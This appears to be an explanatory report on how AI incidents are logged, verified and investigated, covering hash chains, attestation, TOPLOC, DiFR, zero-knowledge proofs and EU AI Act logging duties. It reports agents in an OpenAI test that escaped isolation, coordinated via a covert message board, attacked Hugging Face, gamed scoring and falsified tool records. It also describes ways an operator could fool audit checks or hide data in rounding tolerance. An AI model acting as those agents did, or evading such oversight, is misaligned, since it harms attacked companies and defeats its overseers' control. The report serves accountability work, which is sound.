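A hash can show whether a log entry has changed since it was hashed, but not whether the entry was true. If the serving code adds a steering vector at strength 6 and logs a strength of 0, the false entry will still pass a check against the hash chain and the regulator's copy of its root. Brömme warns that a compromised logging system could suppress a real message and record a harmless one in its place.

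Missing entries are just as difficult. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system, because an action that bypasses the recorder is not logged. Some gaps are unintentional. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that for at least four weeks in 2025 a Microsoft product didn't log some administrative changes that its documentation said it would. The OECD AI incident monitor's entry *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) reports a separate flaw that let users reach files through Copilot without leaving an audit entry. It also reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw without telling customers.

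The best check is to compare the bank's log with evidence the bank doesn't control. The consumer group knows when it sent its 100 June questions and has saved the replies. If the log contains only 97 of the questions, or a reply that differs from the group's copy, the investigator has a reason to doubt the rest of the log. The bank could make such checks easier by giving each customer a receipt with the hash of the log entry, although they still wouldn't detect a false steering strength in the log.

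### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation gives an overseer some evidence about the program that writes the log. Some processors can run a program in a protected area of memory, hash what it loads, and sign the hash with a key that depends on a secret the manufacturer built into the chip. At the bank, the process might go like this:

1. The auditor inspects the serving code and model files and works out the hash they should produce.
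2. She sends the server a random number, so that it can't reuse an old statement.
3. The processor signs that number, the hash of what it loaded, and a public key that the program has just created.
4. She checks the signature and compares the hash with her own.
5. The program signs each reply and log entry with the matching private key, which stays in protected memory.

If the code the investigator inspected logs the true steering strength, an entry with a valid signature should contain the true strength. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest also attesting the gateway through which an agent uses its tools, to make the recorder harder to bypass, but they leave this for future work. They note that a stolen key or a hardware flaw would still defeat attestation.

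The statement covers only what the processor hashed. If the program later reads its system prompt from a database, fetches a brochure or loads a vector by name, the bank can change any of these without affecting the attested hash. To cover them, the program would have to hash each item as it loads it and include that hash in the signed entry. The bank could also send investment questions to a second server with no attestation, so the auditor should check that the replies customers received carry valid signatures.

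Attestation also requires both sides to trust the processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) deals with cases where they don't. Attestation needs suitable hardware and careful setup, but it takes much less computation than a full mathematical proof because the processor doesn't have to prove each calculation.

### Fingerprints of the computation

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can check the computation itself using TOPLOC, which saves a small fingerprint of the activations. According to the summary in *VeriLLM* (2025), TOPLOC compresses the 128 largest values in the final layer into 258 bytes every 32 tokens. A 2,000-token conversation needs about 16 KB, compared with 2.6 GB for the full activations of the 80-layer model described earlier.

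The auditor runs the finished text through her copy of the model and compares the values. Computers store such numbers as a power of two and a set of digits. *TOPLOC* (2025) counts how many of the powers differ and measures how far apart the digits are. The check passes if both stay below set limits, which allow for rounding differences between machines. Because she already has the whole text, the model can process all the tokens together instead of generating them one at a time. *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025) says the check is about 100 times faster than rerunning the model in full and can catch changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision.

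A steering vector would normally change the fingerprint too, but code that adjusts the token probabilities after the last layer would not. The bank could also cheat by generating the answer with the steered system, running the unsteered model over the finished text, and saving the fingerprint from that second run.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a check that makes this harder. If the auditor knows the random seed, she can work out which token the unaltered model should have picked at each point. Rounding may cause an occasional mismatch, but an answer written by a different system should produce more. The provider does no extra work. The seed must come from a rule that both sides fixed in advance. Otherwise, if the unaltered model would name the bank's fund one time in five, the bank could try about five seeds, get that answer from the unaltered model, and pass the check.

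Auditors can check a random sample of answers, which works well for changes that affect most of them. But if the bank steers only one answer in 100, a sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including a steered one. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes a way to audit a provider without warning. The provider publishes a hash of its model and gives each user a commitment (a hash that fixes the logged values) to the logits behind the reply. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, then reveals herself and demands a proof. The provider has to store about 1 KB per token until the deadline for requesting an audit.

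### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank could show an auditor that weights with a published hash produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the weights. The bank would turn the computation into a very large set of equations and answer random challenges about them. If even one multiplication were wrong, the answers would almost certainly fail the auditor's checks.

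These proofs used to be far too slow for a chatbot. In tests for *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights, though checking the proof took only 2.4 seconds. The paper's own method fixes all intermediate values with a tree of hashes in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network. This takes much less computing, but it checks only a sample of the computation.

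The time needed for full proofs is falling quickly. *Sable* (November 2026) reports between 0.48 and 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token on a model with 32 billion weights, which is 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM. Some of the gain comes from a faster graphics processor. If the rate held, a 2,000-token conversation would take roughly 30 to 50 seconds to prove, and the bank would need four to six such processors running all day for its 10,000 conversations. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. FlashProve, a competing system, hides them and takes a similar time per weight in use. Other software is still slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens from the smallest GPT-2 model, which dates from 2019, took 104 seconds on ordinary processors.

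| Method | What it ties together | Main cost | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attestation | The program and files loaded at the start, and the replies that program signs | Suitable hardware | Prompts, documents and vectors loaded later without a hash |
| TOPLOC | Weights, full input and final-layer activations | 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus the auditor's run | Adjustments after the last layer, and fingerprints from a second, clean run |
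| DiFR | Weights, full input, seed and output | The auditor's run | Changes that affect very few answers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Hash of the weights, input and output | Seconds to minutes of computing per answer | Answers for which the bank produces no proof |

All four methods largely fail to cover retrieval. They can establish that the brochure's text was in the input, but not that the ranking rule treated the bond fund fairly, unless the check also covers the search software. Every method also compares the system with an agreed reference, so the bank will pass if the agreed weights already favour its fund or the agreed prompt contains the line about mentioning it first.

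### Why a replay may give a different answer

An investigator with every item in the minimum record may still get different words when she runs the June system again, even with the same seed. This happens because the computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

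Graphics processors split long sums into pieces, and how they split them can depend on how many requests they are handling at once. The last digits of a customer's token probabilities on 3 June therefore depended partly on how many other people were using the assistant. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens nearly tie, it can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

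*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites two 2025 studies which found that many fast serving programs give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, the batch size and the kernels (the low-level programs that do the arithmetic) stay the same. The bank could record all three, but batch size is awkward to log because it changes constantly as requests arrive and finish. Batch-invariant kernels make logging it unnecessary by adding up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but they run somewhat slower. They don't guarantee the same result on a different type of processor or after a kernel update, so if a court asks for a replay three years later, it may require hardware the bank has thrown away.

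The auditor often doesn't need an exact replay. She can feed the saved reply to her copy and compare the probabilities, or ask the question 100 times with and without the suspected change. Both methods tolerate small rounding differences, but an operator can exploit that tolerance. In a worst-case estimate from the same paper, someone who controlled every output could use it to hide about 0.1 bits of information per token. That comes to 200 bits in a 2,000-token conversation, enough for a 25-character message. An operator might also be able to use the tolerance to favour its own fund when the model's choice between two funds is very close.

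### How long to keep the evidence

Companies delete much of this material within weeks. In 2025, Anthropic kept it for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when the company had detected a violation of its usage policies, according to Ezell and colleagues. OpenAI keeps the prompts and replies in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, according to a summary of its documentation by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Microsoft's audit logs for other companies' AI applications last 180 days, and organisations have to pay for them separately.

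OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved business customers zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and replies by default. At OpenAI, eligibility also depends on the endpoint and the use, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies. If the bank rented a model on these terms, its own logs might be the only copy of a conversation, and any instructions the provider had added to the prompt could be lost permanently. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, but suggest that strict eligibility rules could reduce some kinds of misuse.

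There are good reasons not to store every conversation. People tell a savings assistant about their debts, illnesses and divorces, and thieves could steal the records or curious staff could read them. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping descriptive data rather than raw text where possible, redacting what remains, and logging who reads it. They also warn against using audit logs as an excuse to monitor workers or customers.

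Encryption can let an operator erase the content of a log entry without altering the log itself. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the log is a chain that contains only hashes, and each event's content is stored elsewhere, encrypted with its own key. An investigator can get the keys to three entries out of a thousand without being able to read the others. To erase an entry, the operator destroys the keys that unlock it, and the chain still passes its checks. The software derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so an entry isn't erased while the batch key can still recover its key. A court that obtained the batch key could also read the entire batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this kind of erasure satisfies European data protection law.

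The bank could also set different retention periods for different parts of the record. Weight hashes, prompt templates, steering vectors and code versions contain little or no customer data, so it could keep them for many years. It could keep conversations for a shorter period and extend that period as soon as someone complained. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where agents help people make financial decisions. The customer with £10,000, for example, doesn't need the money for five years, so she may not notice a poor recommendation until long after a 30-day log has been deleted. An investigator could then use the system's configuration to estimate how often the assistant recommended the fund to people who asked her question. To establish what it told her, the investigator would need a copy of the conversation that she had saved, and a hash of the visible conversation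 in the bank's log to confirm that the copy was genuine.

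## How investigations have used the evidence

An investigator with a complete and unaltered log still has to decide which parts of it matter. Ezell and colleagues propose a method for investigating AI agent incidents that borrows from accident investigation. Aviation investigators sort the causes of a crash into levels, from a pilot's slip up to the airline's management practices. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI incidents in a similar way and list the evidence needed to test each one.

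### Causes and the evidence that tests them

Their framework has three kinds of cause:

- System causes come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, training method, system prompt and scaffolding.
- Contextual causes come from a particular use, such as a vague task, a broken tool or a misleading web page.
- Cognitive errors are mistakes in handling the task. The agent may overlook an input, misread it, choose badly, or carry out a good choice badly. The term describes visible behaviour and doesn't imply that a model thinks as a person does.

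In one example, a customer support agent normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. When a limit on requests blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. An investigator who examined only the weights and the system prompt would find nothing wrong, but a record of the tool's errors would show the failed lookup.

Change logs and system documents mostly help identify system causes, and information about tools helps identify contextual ones. For a cognitive error, the investigator needs the agent's actions and any reasoning it wrote down. Written reasoning can help identify all three kinds of cause, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

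The four mechanisms fit into this framework unevenly:

| Mechanism | Place in the framework | Evidence that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | System cause: training data, feedback or training method | Change log for each model version, and access to the model |
| System prompt | System cause | The prompt in the activity log, and its change log |
| Retrieval | Contextual cause for a document, system cause for the search code | The retrieved text, the tool's version and errors, and the code's change log |
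| Steering vector | No entry of its own | The steering configuration, which the investigator would have to request separately |

Retrieval appears under two kinds of cause because the brochure was information the bank's assistant received, while the engineer's ranking rule was part of the bank's software. Ezell and colleagues accept that the boundaries between such categories can be unclear, and recommend choosing the category that best helps identify a remedy.

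In Ezell and colleagues' list, the entry closest to steering is training methods, which covers edits to the weights guided by research into a model's internals. But a steering vector doesn't change the weights, so it fits better with the scaffolding. Ezell and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive and that investigators should be able to add to it. An investigator who used the list as it stands could collect every item without asking whether the serving code altered the activations.

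Public databases of AI incidents seldom contain enough evidence for investigators to use the framework. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor find their cases in news articles, which rarely include logs or system documents. One entry attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias". With more evidence, an investigator might be able to tell whether the problem came from the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers. Developers have that kind of evidence but little incentive to publish what they find in it.

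### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that serve its models, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes their effects. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have. An outsider might instead have suspected a new checkpoint or a cheaper, quantized copy.

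Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quotes the company's dates for two bugs. One affected a "small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and grew worse from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic reported on its status page that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025).

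At its worst, in one hour on 31 August, the routing error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. "Small percentage" may describe the month as a whole, but it does not reflect this peak.

The bugs would have been difficult to diagnose. They overlapped, so a Sonnet 4 user at the end of August could have run into more than one. They also came and went, and Anthropic was running its models on three kinds of hardware. Complaints about one bug would have been mixed with complaints about another, and with ordinary variation between answers.

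A fault that affects few requests also barely changes an average score. Suppose a working server answers 90 per cent of test questions correctly and a faulty one answers 70 per cent correctly. If 1 per cent of requests reach the faulty server, the overall score falls from 90 to 89.8 per cent. A tester would need about 180,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it for the drop to equal two standard errors. If 16 per cent of requests reach the faulty server, the score falls to 86.8 per cent, and she would need about 800 answers from each period. If a log shows which server gave each answer, she can compare the two servers directly and needs only about 30 answers from each.

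Privacy rules can slow investigations. If engineers need permission to open customers' conversations, they may have only a complaint that an answer was bad, without the answer itself. A log of servers and software versions avoids part of the problem because it contains no conversation text.

A serving fault looks like a changed model to users because it changes the distribution of answers, but an overseer who compared hashes of the weights and prompts could find that everything matched. Replaying a corrupted answer on a trusted copy would point to a cause outside those files, but would not show whether it was a fault or a deliberate adjustment. OpenAI ended GPT-4o's sycophancy by restoring an older checkpoint, but that would not fix a serving fault, because a misrouted or misconfigured server would keep producing bad answers with the older weights.

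### The evidence from the Hugging Face break-in

The investigators who examined OpenAI's agents in July 2026 had far more evidence, and they explained how they had checked it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

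OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit a specified software weakness. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They recovered more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and each transcript contained one agent's prompts, actions and unedited reasoning. They could follow a request from one agent to another, and see how each had reasoned about it, by tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them.

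They didn't have most of this at the start:

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the agents' activity on the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30 per cent, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90 per cent |

OpenAI had assembled the first sets by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds agents that did what the searcher already suspects, but can miss agents that planned or encouraged it. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied the relevant week's ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the board's address.

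The larger set helped the investigators correct some basic misunderstandings. They had thought the word "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, referred to a stage of a joint project. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

To estimate how complete the final set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They found the action for 93 messages. For another six they identified the likely author but not the action, and for one they found neither. This is a good check because it doesn't rely on OpenAI's description of its own search. With a sample of this size, the true share of messages that can be traced to an action could plausibly be between about 86 and 97 per cent. The sample came from the main board, so it didn't cover what agents said elsewhere.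 OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages sent through the software store, but the investigators didn't examine that figure closely.

### Gaps and unreliable records

Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' containers, the isolated environments in which they ran, were reset. A reset erased recent entries from an agent's transcript but left its messages on the board. Using a second method, the investigators estimated that resets had removed 3 to 4 per cent of these agents' activity. Other transcripts stopped early. None of the transcripts had times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

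An earlier loss was more serious. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the software store on 4 July, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh installation, and it says this erased the messages on an earlier board. The investigators saw one transcript from before 6 July and no board messages posted between 26 June and 6 July. They had only OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. An operator can avoid this kind of loss by copying a system before repairing it.

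The surviving records weren't entirely reliable either. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified tool records. The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but couldn't rule out others. OpenAI also copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had made important changes to the board.

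Here the threat to the log came from the system under investigation. Tamper-evident logs can reveal later edits by an agent as well as by an operator, provided the agent can't access the logging software. In October 2026 METR argued that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

### AI agents as investigators

The transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens, were too long for three people to read. At 300 tokens a minute and eight hours a day, one person would need about seven working days to read a million tokens, and about 36 years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 of OpenAI credits. According to Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, the investigators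 warned that relying on these agents could weaken the findings.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

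GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5 per cent of the agents involved. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand, and say they couldn't have done an investigation of this size in the time without AI. That seems right, but it doesn't explain why they had to use a model involved in the incident. A second set of summaries from an unrelated model would have been a useful comparison.

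Counts from simple searches, such as the number of messages, are more reliable than descriptions of the agents' attitudes, which depended on what the analysis agents highlighted.

### What the investigators couldn't explain

In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the investigators had strong evidence about context and the agents' decisions but weak evidence about system causes. They knew what the agents had been told to do and could read the messages that had influenced the agents. They could also point to a contextual cause in the test itself. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

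But impossible tasks don't explain why these agents responded by attacking another company. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal model, and OpenAI redacted some details of its training and use. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from each other. The investigators couldn't pursue this because it was outside their agreed scope.

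The investigators couldn't run the model. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident, and that its own researchers had no access. The investigators therefore couldn't examine the model's activations, or repeat the test with solvable tasks or without the message board to see whether the behaviour went away. When xAI investigated Grok's antisemitic posts, it could remove lines from the prompt and try again. Since OpenAI says it encrypted the model, a later investigator might still be able to run such experiments if the company allowed it.

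### The dispute over OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. Its agreement with the investigators excluded earlier message boards that agents had used in training since May, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the company's safeguards, and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI also had the right to redact the report. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 of the more than 100 passages of the agents' original reasoning in their private report, and they had to paraphrase others.

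OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand and didn't check its claims. The two reports therefore confirm each other less than two separate inquiries would, particularly since OpenAI drew on the investigators' work.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, criticized AI companies for ignoring safety practices that other industries have long followed. She said outside experts can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have intellectual property to protect, so AI companies could allow the same. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that other experts called for a new federal agency that could investigate AI companies without needing an invitation.

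In a footnote to the report, Wijk and colleagues explain why METR accepted the terms. They write that METR's work depends on good relations with developers, and that they didn't want to discourage companies from disclosing incidents or inviting outsiders to investigate them. They admit that these concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but stand by their conclusions. They also thought the investigation set a strong precedent. METR took no payment, though it accepted the credits for the analysis.

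The admission matters because OpenAI could decline to invite METR next time. But the investigators did get better evidence by saying publicly and privately what was missing. OpenAI had planned one visit but invited them back twice after they questioned whether the data was complete. They also state that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The limits on scope probably did more harm than the redactions. If the bank could restrict an inquiry to June, the investigator might describe every recommendation from that month accurately but have no answers from March to compare them with.

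A narrow scope is also a problem when an incident may be part of a pattern. In September 2026, reports emerged that AI agents had set up another message board, this time on a German wiki. The Next Web reports that about half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, and that, according to public server logs, much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Anyone could have chosen those names or rented those servers, so the evidence was only suggestive. The European Commission then confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, according to Fortune (2026). This greatly strengthened the link to the company, but the wiki's logs couldn't show which model was responsible or what instructions it had received. Two members of the US Congress had already asked OpenAI whether it knew of incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack. One of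 them said the company had refused to answer.

METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. According to The Decoder, these inquiries would cover the agents' apparent motives and how training had produced them. The Hugging Face report does not cover the role of training.

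Giving evaluators more access doesn't necessarily let the public see more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its assessments, but Anthropic says it can't make all the relevant information public, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Three weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. An evaluator with access like METR's may be able to explain an incident that outsiders can't, but if the evidence lies in the training details, other researchers may have no way to check the explanation.

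## What the law requires to be recorded

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in saw what OpenAI agreed to show them. A regulator can demand evidence, but a company can hand over only what it has kept, so the evidence a regulator can get depends heavily on which records the law requires companies to keep.

The European Union's AI Act has some of the most detailed rules. Suppose the bank also offers its assistant in Ireland, where the Act applies. Courts have barely begun to interpret the Act, and it never mentions system prompts or steering vectors, so how it applies to them must mostly be inferred from its general wording.

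### High-risk systems and the new dates

The Act's logging rules cover only "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, lists the uses that count as high-risk. In banking and insurance, the listed uses are assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance. Recommending a savings product isn't on the list, so the Act probably doesn't require the bank to log its assistant's conversations. If the bank also used the assistant to decide who gets a loan, that use would be high-risk.

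The duties for the listed uses, including loan assistants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

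Systems already in use by the new dates are mostly exempt from these rules until their design changes significantly. A bank that launched a loan assistant in 2026 might therefore have to show in 2029 that the assistant's design had not changed significantly, which would be hard without a version history.

### What Article 12 logs must contain

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The full text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, gives three purposes for the logs. They should help to identify risks and "substantial modifications", support the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and support monitoring by the deployer. (The provider develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. A bank that builds its own assistant is both.)

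The Article specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. If the same list applied to the bank, the bank would have to record which document index the assistant had searched. For a loan assistant, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

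It is unclear whether a new system prompt is one of them. On a narrow reading, the log covers what happens while the system runs, such as questions, answers and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* describes current practice similarly, as logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It calls these logs inadequate because they don't show how people and the system worked together. They could also miss three of the four mechanisms. A log of "inputs" might contain only the customer's question, without the system prompt or the brochure, and a model version does not record steering.

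appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* takes a broader view. It connects the same Article to records of training experiments, unique identifiers for datasets, and a run number from which an engineer can reconstruct how a model was made. An overseer with those records could trace fine-tuning back to the advisers' transcripts.

The broader reading seems better, at least for changes to the system itself. A log can hardly help identify a substantial modification if the bank's engineers can change the prompt, the ranking rule or the steering strength without leaving an entry. But Article 12 doesn't say the log must hold the full text of the prompt, so a version number might be enough.

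Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An entry from 3 June could be deleted in early December. Financial institutions must keep their logs as part of the documents that financial services law already requires, which can mean keeping them for longer. MiFID II, the EU's main investment law, requires firms to keep communications about client orders for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and to give the client a copy on request. A chat that leads a customer to buy the bank's fund may well count as such a communication. If so, the bank would have to keep the savings conversation, which the AI Act does not require it to keep, but not necessarily the prompt behind it.

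### Draft standards for logging

Technical standards should eventually make these duties more specific. The draft *AI trustworthiness framework* from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is meant to show providers how to comply with Article 12. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's operation from the automatic logs to check that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. That supports the broader reading, because the check requires knowing which weights, prompt and code were running. The draft also has a section on events that may indicate a substantial modification.

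ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of an international standard numbered ISO/IEC 24970, describes what an AI log can include. Its examples are easier to match to some mechanisms than others:

- Retrieval fits well, because the draft names the use of stored or external data as a possible source of log entries.
- A system prompt could count as input or as communication between the system's components.
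- Weights and steering vectors could both appear in a "status snapshot", which may record the model's state or active components.

These are options, and the provider decides which events to log according to risk. It must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation, so an overseer who finds no record of a steering vector could at least ask for the provider's reasons for leaving it out.

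The CEN draft requires providers to keep logs for longer if a foreseeable harm is irreversible, until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This would help when a harm takes years to appear, but it probably wouldn't help the customer who put £10,000 into an expensive fund, because the draft counts damage to property as harm only when it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights.

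Providers can't rely on either document yet. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone out for comment. The standards catalogue lists planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for CEN's standard and 14 June 2027 for the European version of the ISO/IEC one. If both are published on schedule, providers will have about six months to build the logs before the first duties begin. A provider that follows a European standard is presumed to comply with the law only once the EU's Official Journal has listed that standard.

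### Ten years of documentation

Articles 11 and 18 also require technical documentation. The provider must write it before releasing a high-risk system, keep it up to date, and store it for ten years after the release. So the bank could have a ten-year-old description of a loan assistant but no log of any decision the assistant made more than six months ago.

Annex IV lists the required contents, which include the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, its general logic, its main design choices, and how its software components fit together. The provider must also describe the relevant changes it has made over the system's life. Test reports must be dated and signed by the people responsible, so an investigator can identify them.

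| Change to a loan assistant | Wording in the Act that probably covers it | What the wording leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | How the provider used or modified a pre-trained model, and what data it trained on | Whether to keep the old checkpoint, or even its hash |
| New system prompt | Design choices and relevant changes | Whether to keep the exact text and the date of each edit |
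| New document or ranking rule | The system's architecture for the search, and "input data" for the retrieved text | Whether each answer's log must include the passages |
| Steering vector | The system's general logic and relevant changes | Whether to identify the vector, its layer and its strength |

The entries in the middle column are interpretations. "Input data" fits retrieval best, because the Act defines it as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. That definition arguably covers the system prompt too.

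A provider could comply with much of this and still leave an overseer with little to work from. For example, the entry "In May we adjusted the assistant's instructions to improve its tone" describes a change but doesn't include the text of the old prompt, so no one could use the entry to run that prompt again.

### When a change becomes a substantial modification

Under Article 3, a change made after a system's release is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification generally requires a new assessment.

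Whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends on what it does and whether the provider planned it, so all four mechanisms can qualify. Suppose an employee adds an instruction to the loan assistant's prompt to treat short employment histories as a warning sign, and the assistant becomes less accurate for young applicants and recent immigrants. That instruction could be a substantial modification, while a full retraining might not be if the bank had described it in advance.

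Under this exception for planned changes, a bank that retrains its model every month on new repayment data can describe the method and its limits once instead of going through twelve assessments a year. But the exception also gives providers a reason to describe their plans loosely. If the bank's plan allows staff to "refine the prompt as needed", the bank could argue that it had foreseen almost any edit. A regulator should probably reject that argument, because an assessor can't evaluate a plan that vague.

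Responsibility can also move between companies. If the bank buys a loan assistant and then substantially modifies it, Article 25 makes the bank the provider, with the provider's duties to document the system and keep its logs. The original seller normally has to cooperate and supply the necessary information. An employee who edits a prompt may therefore shift legal responsibility to the bank without realising it, and the parties would need a record of the edit to settle who was responsible on a given date.

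### What authorities can demand

For a bank, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. The provider must hand over its logs and the documents that show compliance if the authority makes a reasoned request. The authority can also get full access to the training, validation and testing data where it needs them for its work. The Act gives it access to source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has found that the documents and tests were not enough.

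The code that adds a steering vector is clearly source code. The vector and the model's weights are files of numbers, and the Act doesn't specify whether the stricter test applies to them. It mentions a trained model's parameters in one place, where it lets an independent assessment body examine them as a last resort. The EU's general product rules also allow authorities to demand technical information and access to embedded software. An authority could reasonably use that power to ask for a prompt or a vector, although a company might contest the request.

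The 2026 amendments strengthened the powers of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. With some exceptions, including for many financial institutions, it now has sole charge of AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model and of those built into very large online platforms. ChatGPT seems to belong to the first group and Grok on X to the second.

The Office can order a company to give it access to a system, explain how the system works, and retain all the data the Office considers necessary to check compliance. Such an order after Grok's "white genocide" replies could have secured the altered prompt that xAI never published, provided the Office could connect the request to a duty under the Act. But an order can preserve only data that still exists when the company receives it, so it can't recover an overwritten prompt or activations that the server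 discarded within seconds.

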